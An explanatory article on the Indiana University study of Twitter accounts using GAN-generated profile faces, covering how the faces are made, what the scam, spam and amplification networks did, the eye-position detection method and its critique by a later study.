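# Fake Twitter Profiles with AI-Generated Faces: The Indiana University Study

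## Why fake accounts used GAN faces, and what the study set out to measure

Some fake social media accounts use a portrait of a person who does not exist. In *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) described 1,420 Twitter accounts with such portraits and found them promoting scams, posting spam and coordinating to repost the same sources. From a random sample of active users, they estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of accounts, or around 10,000 on a given day, had such a picture.

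The portraits came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that dates from 2014. The authors had gathered most of their data before Twitter became X in July 2023, and they kept the old name.

### How a GAN produces a face

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, takes either a real image from the training collection or one from the generator and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, because each improves in response to the other.

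Training alternates between the two. The discriminator's settings shift so that real images score higher and generated ones lower, then the generator's settings shift so that its images score higher. Both steps work on the same quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* is a real image, *z* the random input, *G(z)* the generated image and *D* the discriminator's probability. Training the discriminator pushes the sum up, and training the generator pushes it down. With enough capacity and training, the generated images should follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can then do no better than output one half every time. Early in training, however, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term then goes flat and gives the generator almost nothing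 to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log *D(G(z))* instead, which leads to the same end point and gives a much stronger signal at this early stage.

After training, only the generator is needed to make faces. It turns each new set of random numbers into a new face that generally resembles the training photographs but isn't a copy of any of them.

The 2014 experiments produced small pictures of digits, faces and objects. Faces good enough for a profile page came from Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) at the chip maker Nvidia. Their paper, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a redesigned generator called StyleGAN. Older designs fed random numbers into the first layer only. StyleGAN first converts them into an intermediate code, which adjusts every layer, from a coarse 4 by 4 grid up to the full 1,024 by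 1,024 pixels. The coarse layers control pose, face shape and glasses, the middle ones control smaller facial features, and the fine ones control mostly colour and texture. Separate random noise determines details such as the position of individual hairs. The team also assembled a new collection of face photographs, Flickr-Faces-HQ, for training.

Most StyleGAN pictures still contained blobs that looked like water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs to a normalisation step that erased information about the relative strength of signals inside the network, and redesigning the step removed them. They also dropped a training scheme that began with low-resolution images and worked upwards, because it could leave teeth and eyes stuck in place when they should have moved smoothly across the picture. The new version,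 StyleGAN2, reduced the usual measure of distance between generated and real faces from 4.40 to 2.84 (lower is better).

Nvidia's researchers released the code and the trained networks for both versions, so people who wanted faces didn't have to train a network themselves. In February 2019 the software engineer Phillip Wang made it unnecessary to run one, too, by putting StyleGAN behind a web page, thispersondoesnotexist.com, that showed a new face at every reload. CNN's *Why websites are churning out fake images of people (and cats)* reported about 8 million visitors within weeks. Wang was already worried about misuse, and hoped the site would make people more aware of what the technology could do. The site switched to StyleGAN2 shortly after its release, according to *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024), the other large study of such pictures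 on Twitter.

### A portrait with no original

People who run fake accounts have traditionally used other people's photographs, which are easy to expose. A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture elsewhere on the web, so a stolen or stock photograph tends to lead back to its source. A newly generated face has no source to find. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), two officials at Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote that the operators were probably trying to get past outside investigators who rely on reverse image searches. Ben Nimmo added in an interview with Bond (2022), in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*, that a person who does not exist will never complain about a stolen photograph.

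All of this is inference by investigators and not testimony from the operators, though it fits how the pictures turned up in practice.

The first big case came in December 2019, when Facebook removed a network built around The BL, a US-based media company that it linked to Epoch Media Group, another US media organisation. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, listed 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, run by people in the United States and Vietnam. Some of the accounts had AI-generated portraits and posed as Americans to join groups and post The BL's material, much of it about US politics. The analysis company Graphika named its report on the network *#OperationFFS*, short for "Fake Face Swarm".

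Later retellings go slightly beyond what Facebook published. Ricker and colleagues write that more than $9 million was spent on advertisements promoting Donald Trump. Gleicher put the network's total advertising, including that of its authentic accounts, at no more than $9.5 million and did not break the sum down by subject. Facebook also did not publish how many of the 610 accounts had a generated face.

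On LinkedIn, the purpose was commercial. Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, got a friendly message from a "Keenan Ramsey", who mentioned a group they both belonged to and then pitched communications software. NPR reported the exchange in March 2022 in *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake*. Six months later, Goldstein and DiResta (2022) published a study of 1,003 fake LinkedIn accounts with GAN portraits, all used to find sales leads. According to TechRadar, the fake profile made the first approach, and a real salesperson took over if the target showed interest. The profiles listed more than 70 businesses, some of which told NPR that they had hired outside marketers. Goldstein and DiResta point out that invented biographies, generated portraits and accounts run by paid contractors were already familiar from political propaganda.

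By the end of 2022, covert campaigns routinely used GAN portraits. Nimmo and Agranovich reported that their use had risen rapidly since 2019, and that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta disrupted in 2022 included accounts that probably had GAN pictures. This figure counts every network in which some accounts had such a picture, so it doesn't show how many accounts were involved or what share of all users they made up.

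The pictures may not have helped much. Meta removes networks for their behaviour, and Nimmo and Agranovich maintained that a generated face did nothing to protect an account from removal. Bond cites research in which people had only a 50% chance of telling a generated face from a real one, but Nimmo told her that people begin to spot them after seeing 200 or 300. A generated face can therefore give a trained investigator another reason to look at an account, while an ordinary user who comes across one in a reply lacks that practice.

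### The questions and the data

The Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University studies manipulation on social platforms. Its director, Filippo Menczer, is a professor of informatics at the university. Kai-Cheng Yang earned a doctorate at Indiana and was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University when the study came out. Danishjeet Singh was an undergraduate in computer science and a research assistant at OSoMe.

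Yang and colleagues asked what accounts with GAN faces do, what they are for, and how common they are. Neither question had a systematic answer in early 2024, five years after the faces became freely available. Outsiders relied on scattered news stories, short notices by the platforms and the work of hobbyists. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the platforms' reluctance to share data and detailed analyses, and the cases above support them. Facebook could have counted the generated portraits in The BL's network but published only the network's size, and Meta could have given a number of accounts for 2022 but gave only a proportion of networks.

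Academic work on detection did not fill the gap, because most of it tested whether software could separate generated faces from real ones in prepared collections of portraits. Twitter differs from those collections because many profile pictures show no face, and generated faces are so rare that even a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

The authors chose GANs over other image generators because GAN faces look real, are easy to obtain, and share features that make them recognisable, above all the near-constant position of the eyes. Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, do not produce faces with those features, so the study's count excludes accounts that use them.

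The study rests on three datasets:

- TwitterGAN: 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN faces, which the authors and a Twitter user called @conspirator0 found by hand.
- AcademicGAN: 10,000 GAN faces from a commercial supplier, which served to fix where the eyes should be.
- RandomTwitter: 254,275 accounts that appeared in a 1% sample of live tweets on 1 June 2023, shortly before Twitter cut off the authors' access.

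The authors could use TwitterGAN to answer the first question only for the groups that somebody happened to notice. They needed a random sample to answer the second.

### Versions of the study, and a second count

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) posted a preprint of the study in January 2024, covering 1,353 accounts in six groups. A July revision raised the total to 1,420, and the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* published the study under the same title on 18 September 2024.

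The 67 additional accounts all belong to one group, which posted text written by ChatGPT. The authors collected this group on 31 January 2024, and it does not appear in the first version. The other six groups are the same size in both versions. The prevalence estimate is also unchanged, because it comes from the separate random sample.

Some other figures should have changed between the two versions but did not. The number of accounts outside the largest group rose from 287 to 354, but the average numbers of followers, followed accounts and tweets for these accounts are the same to two decimal places, as are the standard deviations. Adding 67 accounts would almost certainly have changed them, so the published averages probably describe the original 1,353 accounts. The same may be true of the share that a bot detector flagged, which is 75.2% in both versions.

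The authors also became more confident about the pictures. In the January version, they conceded that they could not definitively determine the nature of the accounts because the faces are so realistic. In the journal version, they dropped that sentence and cited their reading of the literature and their review of many GAN faces. Both versions list the same evidence: the position of the eyes, visible defects, watermarks on some of the pictures, and signs that the accounts acted together.

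An independent check on the prevalence estimate appeared between the two versions. In April 2024, Jonas Ricker of Ruhr University Bochum and four co-authors released a preprint, the Ricker study, which they later presented at the security conference RAID. They had collected 14,989,385 Twitter profile pictures between 7 and 15 March 2023, less than three months before the Indiana sample, and searched them with an automated detector trained on faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com.

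## What the 1,420 accounts did: scams, spam and coordinated amplification

### How the authors assembled the collection

Yang and colleagues gathered TwitterGAN between November 2022 and January 2024, one group at a time. When they or @conspirator0 noticed a suspicious account, the team checked its picture for signs of a GAN and compared the face with the name, since some operators had chosen names that did not fit the face's apparent gender or ethnicity. They also looked at what the account did and whom it followed. In some groups the members followed one another, had similar profiles and posted in the same pattern, which suggested that someone was running them together and led the team to more members.

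While Twitter's free data interface was open, the authors used it to download most of the profiles and recent tweets. After Twitter closed it, they copied the rest by hand from the website. The result was six groups and seven unconnected accounts:

| Group | Accounts | Collected | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| astroturf | 1,066 | 8 April 2023 | Retweeted a common set of accounts |
| elon_watch | 246 | 3 February 2023 | Replied to people with scams involving Elon Musk |
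| chatgpt | 67 | 31 January 2024 | Posted text written by ChatGPT |
| sunday | 18 | 5 March 2023 | Promoted one user's tweets |
| blue_check | 11 | 10 November 2022 | Paid for Twitter's blue checkmark |
| ind_acc | 7 | Various dates | Individual accounts outside any group |
| bart | 5 | 2 February 2023 | Posted hashtags and links to YouTube and Tumblr |

Two of the researchers independently reviewed 604 of the accounts to find out what they were for. They looked at all 354 accounts outside the astroturf group and a random 250 from within it, because its members behaved so similarly that a sample seemed enough. The published results describe each group's typical conduct but, except for the paid checkmarks, do not show how many accounts used each tactic.

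### Scams, spam and retweets

Nearly every account had a believable name, and many also had a detailed personal description. None disclosed that its picture was AI-generated.

The elon_watch accounts replied to other people's tweets with what looked like a screenshot of Elon Musk's Twitter feed. In it, Musk appeared to tell readers to google certain keywords and thank him later. Musk had never posted these messages, and the search led to scam websites. Sending readers to Google kept the scam sites' addresses out of the tweets. That may have helped the accounts get past spam filters, although the paper does not discuss why the operators chose this method.

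The bart accounts were cruder. They repeatedly posted the same messages, with far too many hashtags and with links to YouTube videos and Tumblr pages.

Two groups engaged in coordinated amplification, in which many accounts under common direction repost the same sources to make them look popular. The 18 sunday accounts did this for a single Twitter user. The 1,066 astroturf accounts did it for a whole set of sources, and the five they retweeted most were:

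- Elon Musk
- Donald Trump Jr.
- Fox News
- the official account of the US president, at that time Joe Biden
- Crunchyroll, a company that distributes anime

Yang and colleagues could not work out the motive, and the list doesn't suggest an obvious one. A campaign for either American party would be unlikely to promote both Biden and Trump Jr., or an anime distributor. The most prominent sources, such as Musk and Fox News, already had large audiences and didn't need help from the astroturf accounts, which had posted only about 15 tweets each, or roughly 16,000 in total. The operators may have been giving new accounts a plausible history before using them for something else, but the researchers found no evidence of a later purpose.

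The chatgpt accounts replied to people with text that read as if a person had written it. The researchers found them only because some had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model". Of the 67 accounts, 44 had a blue checkmark. Under Musk's ownership, Twitter gave the mark to anyone who paid, without verifying their identity, so operators could buy an appearance of legitimacy. The only other accounts with one were the 11 in the blue_check group. The researchers suggest that the cost deterred the rest. This would make sense for the astroturf group, which would have needed more than a thousand subscriptions.

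### Automation, reach and suspension

Repeated scam replies and synchronised retweets already suggested automation. Yang and colleagues also ran all the accounts through BotometerLite, a bot detector that Yang had helped to develop. With a score threshold of 0.5, it labelled 75.2% of them likely bots. This is weaker evidence than the accounts' behaviour, because detectors of this type rely on profile information such as the user name, description and number of followers, and a new account with few followers can look like a bot even if a person runs it. Yang and colleagues note that people operate some accounts with GAN faces by hand.

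Few people followed the accounts. On average, those in astroturf had 9.95 followers, followed 55.68 accounts and had posted 14.91 tweets. The others had 67.75 followers, followed 162.71 accounts and had posted 509.23 tweets. The averages for the others mostly reflect the Musk scam, because 246 of the 287 accounts probably included in them came from elon_watch. Although astroturf makes up three quarters of TwitterGAN, the 287 other accounts had posted about nine times as many tweets in total.

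When Yang and colleagues checked in December 2023, Twitter had suspended every astroturf account but only 14.9% of the others. That percentage covers 287 accounts, of which Twitter had suspended about 43. In the journal version, it seems to cover all 354 accounts outside the astroturf group, but Yang and colleagues had already published the same figure in their January preprint, before they added the chatgpt group. Whether Twitter later acted against the chatgpt accounts is unknown.

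Even if all 43 belonged to elon_watch, about 200 of its 246 accounts had not been suspended ten months after the researchers collected them. These accounts were promoting scams under the name of Twitter's owner. The astroturf accounts, whose harm was far less obvious, were all gone within eight months. A network of more than a thousand new accounts retweeting the same sources may be easier to detect than a few hundred accounts replying to strangers. The researchers do not know what led to the suspensions, so this is only a guess.

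### How typical the accounts were

TwitterGAN contains accounts that somebody noticed, so it is not a random sample and favours groups that were large, repetitive or careless. A single quiet account with a generated portrait had little chance of being included. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset's patterns may not hold elsewhere. The proportions are even less reliable than the list of tactics, because one network, astroturf, supplies 1,066 of the 1,420 accounts. Without it, coordinated retweeting would have looked like a minor activity and scams like the main one.

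The Ricker study provides a better test because its detector selected accounts by their pictures, regardless of what they posted. Ricker and colleagues found 7,723 accounts with GAN faces among users who had tweeted during nine days in March 2023. These accounts were again typically small, with medians of 60 followers and 112 tweets, compared with 165 followers and 3,450 tweets for accounts with other pictures. However, 503 of them had averaged more than 50 tweets a day since they opened.

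About 52% of the accounts with GAN faces were also new, created in the first ten weeks of 2023, compared with 6% of the accounts with other pictures. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with GAN faces and 5% of an equally large random comparison group. Suspension does not prove that an account was fake, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain if most of the GAN-face accounts belonged to ordinary users who preferred artificial portraits.

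Ricker and colleagues found 1,996 accounts with exactly 106 followers each and, by reading their tweets, traced them to a single network, which accounts for much of this activity. Its operators had opened almost all of the accounts between 16 and 20 February 2023, less than three weeks before the data collection began. The accounts had German-sounding user names, and many had an Arabic display name advertising a discount code for two online shops. Each tweet mentioned a user, followed by a meaningless string of words, a link and a Chinese hashtag meaning "This is really useful". The links no longer worked by the time of the analysis, so their purpose remains uncertain, but they may have led to malicious websites or to the advertised shops.

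The accounts outside this cluster also differ from ordinary accounts. If Twitter suspended all 1,996 accounts in the cluster, it must also have suspended about 35% of the other 5,727, which is seven times the rate in the comparison group. Roughly 36% of those other accounts dated from 2023, even assuming that the whole cluster did.

The operators of the cluster also reused pictures, which wasted the main advantage of a GAN face, its protection against reverse image searches. Of the cluster's 1,579 accounts that tweeted in English, 99% had a picture that also appeared on another account in the collection. Another group, of 932 accounts, advertised pornography and escort services in Turkish cities, and 47% of its pictures were duplicates. These operators probably used GAN faces just as a cheap source of portraits.

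By February and March 2024, the accounts that remained looked different. Ricker and colleagues visited 1,000 active ones at random and sorted them by topic:

| Main topic | Share of surviving accounts |
|---|---|
| Politics | 36.1% |
| Finance, mostly cryptocurrency | 33.1% |
| Other businesses and websites | 5.1% |
| Explicit content and escort services | 4.3% |
| Mixed topics or an empty timeline | 21.4% |

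Politics probably made up a smaller share of the original 7,723 accounts, because the largest spam networks had disappeared by then. The table also doesn't show how many of the political accounts belonged to a campaign. Ricker and colleagues warn that a generated picture doesn't necessarily make an account fake, and a person who argues about vaccines may be using an artificial face only to hide their own.

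In both studies, the accounts were generally small and recent, with mass production and frequent spam, but they promoted different things. Pornography and escort services, common among the Turkish accounts, don't appear in any TwitterGAN group. Some of that difference is due to chance, since a single operator could open 2,000 accounts in a few days and change the results of either study. Ricker and colleagues expect the topics to change over time but bulk account creation to continue.

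### Fox8 and later fake accounts on X

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a larger predecessor of the chatgpt group. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of these were harmless. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and when Yang and Menczer searched for accounts with such links, they found a botnet of 1,140 accounts.

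The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. To look like real people, they posted selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites, whereas TwitterGAN's operators used generated faces. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, unlike those in TwitterGAN. They posted original tweets, replies and retweets in fairly even proportions. Software for recognising AI-written text could not reliably tell their tweets from human ones, but their behaviour as a group distinguished them. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had also posted the ChatGPT phrase.

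Fox8 later became an important example in warnings about what might follow. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* (February 2026), Menczer called it the tip of the iceberg, because more careful programmers would filter out the refusals or use models that do not refuse. Menczer also wrote that the bots had gained significant numbers of followers and influence. The original data hardly support this, as the accounts had 74 followers on average, about 14 of whom were other fox8 bots. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which Menczer co-authored, describes groups of AI agents that could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus with little human direction. It discusses what the technology makes possible but doesn't measure how often anyone does this.

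The available measurements for X suggest better-disguised fake accounts more than a larger number of them. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracked covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. Each side had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, and their output fell by half. They posted more images, some of them AI-generated, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Operators tended to reuse old accounts for new campaigns. The typical account still received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts, although about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers. The company left out accounts made for a single message, so its figures are of little use for measuring commercial spam or disposable networks like the February 2023 cluster.

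X has reported much larger numbers. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). A month later it said it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) noted that it was unclear what action X would take, though some coverage treated the announcement as a mass removal.

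Only about 200 of the 200,000 accounts had posted about the effect of AI data centres on electricity prices, the subject that made the news. Some of their cartoons had already appeared in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). OpenAI had traced them to ChatGPT users who were probably in China, and found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI described AI-generated cartoons and comments but did not mention GAN portraits.

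Renée DiResta, who had studied the fake LinkedIn profiles, pointed out how little X had disclosed about the 2026 bot farm. X published a few sample posts but no list of accounts, and it did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. Until 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts from networks it had removed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalled one such release, covering six Chinese and Iranian networks, in which 592,333 of 705,864 tweets had no likes.

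## How the detection method works and where it fails

### Why the eyes line up

StyleGAN varies age, hair and lighting from one face to the next, but it puts the eyes in almost the same place every time because Nvidia's researchers aligned the eyes in its training photographs. For each photograph in the training set, Flickr-Faces-HQ, they located facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, then rotated, scaled and cropped the image to bring these points into standard positions. A generator that learns to imitate such photographs also learns their layout.

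Well before the Indiana study, investigators had noticed that the eyes in AI-generated faces usually appear in the same position. *BLADERUNNER* (Wong, 2022), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described two manual checks. An investigator can lay portraits of equal size side by side and draw lines through the eyes, or superimpose transparent copies to see whether the eyes coincide. Both checks need several pictures and a person to look at them, so Wong wrote software that worked out the usual eye positions from sample faces and compared new pictures with those positions.

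Yang and colleagues took their reference eye positions from AcademicGAN. Its supplier, Generated Photos, trains its own GANs on its own photographs, yet the eyes in its faces are in the same places as those in TwitterGAN. The researchers inferred that the same algorithm had probably produced both sets. The match could also arise if two developers had aligned their training photographs in the same way, so eye position is better evidence that a face came from this type of GAN than that it came from a particular one.

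### From a picture to a score

The method gives each profile picture a score called GANEyeDistance, in five steps:

1. A free program, face_recognition, searches the picture for faces and returns the landmarks of each one. If it finds no face or more than one, the picture gets a score of 1, the maximum.
2. If there is exactly one face, the method averages the landmarks around each eye to find the eye's centre.
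3. It divides the horizontal coordinates by the picture's width and the vertical ones by its height. All positions then lie in a square with sides of length 1, whatever the picture's resolution.
4. It measures how far each eye is from the average position of that eye in AcademicGAN.
5. It adds the two distances and divides the sum by 2√2.

For a picture with one face, the score is therefore

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\lVert l - l_{\mathrm{GAN}} \rVert + \lVert r - r_{\mathrm{GAN}} \rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

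where *l* and *r* are the positions of the left and right eyes, and the other two symbols stand for their expected positions. No two points in the square can be more than √2 apart, so the division keeps the score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means that both eyes are almost exactly where a GAN would put them.

If a picture is 400 pixels wide and high, and each eye is 8 pixels from its expected position, each distance is 8/400, or 0.02, after rescaling. The sum is 0.04, and dividing it by 2√2 (about 2.83) gives a score of about 0.014. Yang and colleagues flagged every picture with a score below 0.02, so this one would be flagged for inspection.

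At this threshold, the method had a recall of 100% on AcademicGAN and 99.4% on TwitterGAN, so it missed fewer than ten of the Twitter accounts. A higher threshold would have found hardly any more of them but flagged many more real photographs.

Neither figure comes from a fully independent test. The researchers calculated the expected eye positions from the AcademicGAN pictures, so the first figure is based on comparing those pictures with their own average. The second is partly circular because eye alignment was one of the signs the researchers used to choose accounts for TwitterGAN. They also considered other evidence, but an account whose generated face had its eyes elsewhere would have been less likely to be included.

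In RandomTwitter, the sample of active users, the program found a face in about 35.7% of the profile pictures, and about 92.3% of those had just one. The first step therefore excluded roughly two thirds of the profiles. The program overlooked faces in some of these, but it probably missed few GAN faces, since it found exactly one face in every AcademicGAN and TwitterGAN picture except one with clear defects. Of the 254,275 profiles, 1,181 (0.46%) scored below 0.02.

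### What the annotators looked for

A portrait of a real person can also get a low score, because the score depends on where the eyes are. Two of the researchers therefore sorted the 1,181 pictures by hand into three categories: highly likely to be GAN-generated, likely, and not generated. Pictures in the first category had clear signs of a GAN, such as visible defects. Those in the second closely resembled GAN faces but lacked definite proof. If either annotator thought a picture was not generated, the researchers counted it as real. Both annotators put 54 pictures in the first category and 113 in the first or second, and the researchers based their prevalence estimate on these two numbers.

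The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which the annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Correcting for chance matters because most of the flagged pictures were real, so two careless annotators who nearly always answered "not generated" would also agree most of the time. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.85 shows that the two annotators applied the same standards, but they could still have made the same mistakes, because they had studied the same literature and the same faces.

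Most of the signs they looked for are outside the face. GANs often produce unrealistic hats and collars, glasses that merge into the skin, misshapen ears, and earrings that blend into the earlobe. Necklaces can also look wrong, and some backgrounds don't look like any real place. Wong adds mismatched earrings, hats that turn into hair, and badly distorted figures beside the main face, which are probably left over from training photographs that showed more than one person.

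Many GAN pictures have none of these defects. Two annotators examined TwitterGAN pictures and agreed that there were clear defects in only 60.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.90. Someone relying on obvious defects would therefore miss about two in five, even though people had assembled the collection partly by looking for defects. The AcademicGAN pictures lack the common defects.

Yang and colleagues recommend that ordinary users look for the same signs. If the picture looks flawless, they suggest checking whether the name fits the face, as they did themselves. But they warn that this test can be inaccurate and biased, and advise against using it without other evidence. A real person would fail it if their name didn't match a stranger's expectations.

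Finally, the researchers suggest starting with one suspicious profile and checking whether the accounts around it have similar portraits, post similar text or retweet the same things. They found many members of the TwitterGAN groups this way, and the method works even if every picture is perfect. But it takes much more time than most people would spend on a stranger's reply.

### A trained classifier puts the method to the test

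Ricker and colleagues trained a detector on examples instead of choosing one feature in advance. A filter first removed pictures with no face or a very small one, which made up 57% of their almost 15 million profile pictures. A ResNet-50, a widely used type of neural network for classifying images, then scored each remaining picture from 0 (real) to 1 (generated).

The generated faces came from thispersondoesnotexist.com and the real ones from Flickr-Faces-HQ. The team uploaded all of them to Twitter as profile pictures and downloaded them again, so that the network would be trained on files that Twitter had already resized and compressed. The team also used profile pictures from accounts with very large followings as real examples, assuming that such users rarely have deceptive portraits.

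The team tested three existing detectors on the original image files and on copies from Twitter. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen generated face a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The best of the three fell from 100% on the originals to 92% on the Twitter copies, and the weakest fell from 83% to 64%. The team's own detector scored 99.98% on the copies.

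In an outside test on TwitterGAN, the classifier built by Ricker and colleagues missed 39 of the 1,420 faces, or 2.75%. Checking eye position missed fewer, but did so by flagging about nine times as large a share of random profiles. Ricker and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of their classifier's detections were wrong. They labelled 1,000 pictures by hand to get this figure but excluded 90 that they could not decide about, so the real error rate may be somewhat higher.

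They then tested GANEyeDistance on 150,000 of their own pictures. It flagged 730, or 0.49%, which is close to the Indiana result. At that rate, their whole collection would have produced about 73,000 candidates, far too many to check by hand.

They also reported a false discovery rate of 85.86%, the share of flagged pictures that were real. This figure equals 1 − (54 + 113)/1,181, which seems to count the 54 most certain cases twice, since the 113 already include them. Counting them once gives a rate of 90.4%, which slightly strengthens the criticism.

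The score falsely flagged only about 0.4% of the random profiles, but these false alarms outnumbered the generated faces by more than nine to one.

Yang and colleagues wanted a score with high recall to narrow down the candidates, and never proposed it as a complete detector. They wrote that a low score could not by itself separate generated faces from real ones. The score worked well for their purpose, leaving two people with 1,181 pictures to inspect instead of 254,275. The criticism does hold for a platform with hundreds of millions of accounts, which could not use the score this way.

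The missed faces are a more serious problem for the study, because no later inspection can recover them. A test based on eye position can miss altered pictures. In their full collection, Ricker and colleagues found 440 pictures that their classifier detected but GANEyeDistance would have missed. They inspected these and judged 303 to be definitely or very likely generated.

They were less sure of these judgements than of their others because GAN inversion, one of their best tools, did not work on misaligned faces. Inversion searches for the input that would make StyleGAN2 reproduce a given picture. A generated face usually comes back almost unchanged, including its background, while a real photograph comes back with visible errors. Using inversion, an annotator had sorted 99 of 100 test pictures correctly.

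The 440 pictures allow an estimate of recall that doesn't rely on TwitterGAN. They make up 5.7% of the classifier's 7,723 detections, and the 303 confirmed ones make up about 4%. Eye position would therefore have found roughly 94% to 96% of the generated faces that the classifier detected, compared with 99.4% in TwitterGAN. The true figure could be lower, because the classifier was also trained on aligned faces and may have missed some of the same altered pictures. A loss of around 5% is still small compared with the uncertainty in the human stage, where the count ranges from 54 to 113 depending on the standard of proof.

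### Diffusion models and newer portraits

Both methods are designed for one type of GAN-generated face. Text-to-image diffusion models learn from many kinds of pictures and don't have to put the eyes in a particular place. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their score and their list of defects might not work on portraits from these models, and cited early research in which techniques for detecting GAN pictures failed on diffusion pictures.

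In 2024 Ricker and colleagues still expected GAN faces to be the most common type of generated face on Twitter, because thispersondoesnotexist.com was free and instant, whereas other generators required payment, technical knowledge or several attempts. That argument has weakened as general-purpose chatbots have become able to make portraits. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports convincing faces made with ChatGPT, which let the researchers specify the person's appearance, as StyleGAN2 had not. A search by eye position today would find only the accounts of operators who still use the older tools.

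It is not clear that automatic detectors have kept up. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico wrote in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) that current tools were not accurate enough to separate real from fake content, but they were summarising earlier work and did not test any detectors. Ricker and colleagues found that detection was worse on Twitter's copies of pictures than on the original files, which is a reason to distrust high scores on originals, whichever generator made them.

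### How well people spot generated faces

Most people do little better than guess when trying to spot StyleGAN faces. In an early experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, participants classified 48.2% of faces correctly, and 59% after training on typical flaws, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore*. A newer test at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University left out pictures with obvious flaws. The 89 ordinary participants got 50.7% right, and the 36 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, got 57.3%, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026).

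The university's announcement, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), presented this as a result about the most advanced generators. However, the faces came from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2019, according to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The result therefore applies to the kind of portrait found in TwitterGAN. It suggests that people have almost no chance of recognising a flawless one from the face alone.

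Gray and colleagues also tested whether advice about defects helps, using faces from StyleGAN3, a later version. Ordinary participants recognised only 31% of these faces as artificial. Another group recognised 51% after about five minutes of training, in which they saw examples of defects and practised with feedback. But once the researchers accounted for how often people called real faces artificial, the trained group was still no better than chance. Super-recognisers recognised 41% without training and 64% with it, and the trained ones did beat chance. The test was harder than judging a typical profile picture, because the researchers had excluded hats and glasses, where GAN defects often appear. Still, the results give little reason to expect a short list of tips to help much.

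Some viewers find other clues. Sulimani and colleagues took faces from Generated Photos, the supplier of AcademicGAN, and removed the hair, accessories, background and colour. Their 54 participants still classified about 65% of faces correctly as real or generated, and two thirds of them mentioned skin texture or similar surface details. The real faces came from a research database, so differences in photography may also have helped participants tell them apart.

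Newer generators have not made fake faces uniformly harder for people to spot. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes an experiment in which 169 people classified 58.4% of faces correctly and found diffusion faces less realistic than GAN faces. A second group nevertheless rated diffusion faces most trustworthy, at 4.70 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real people. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants also judged diffusion faces to be real less often than real faces, while several earlier studies had found the opposite for GAN faces.

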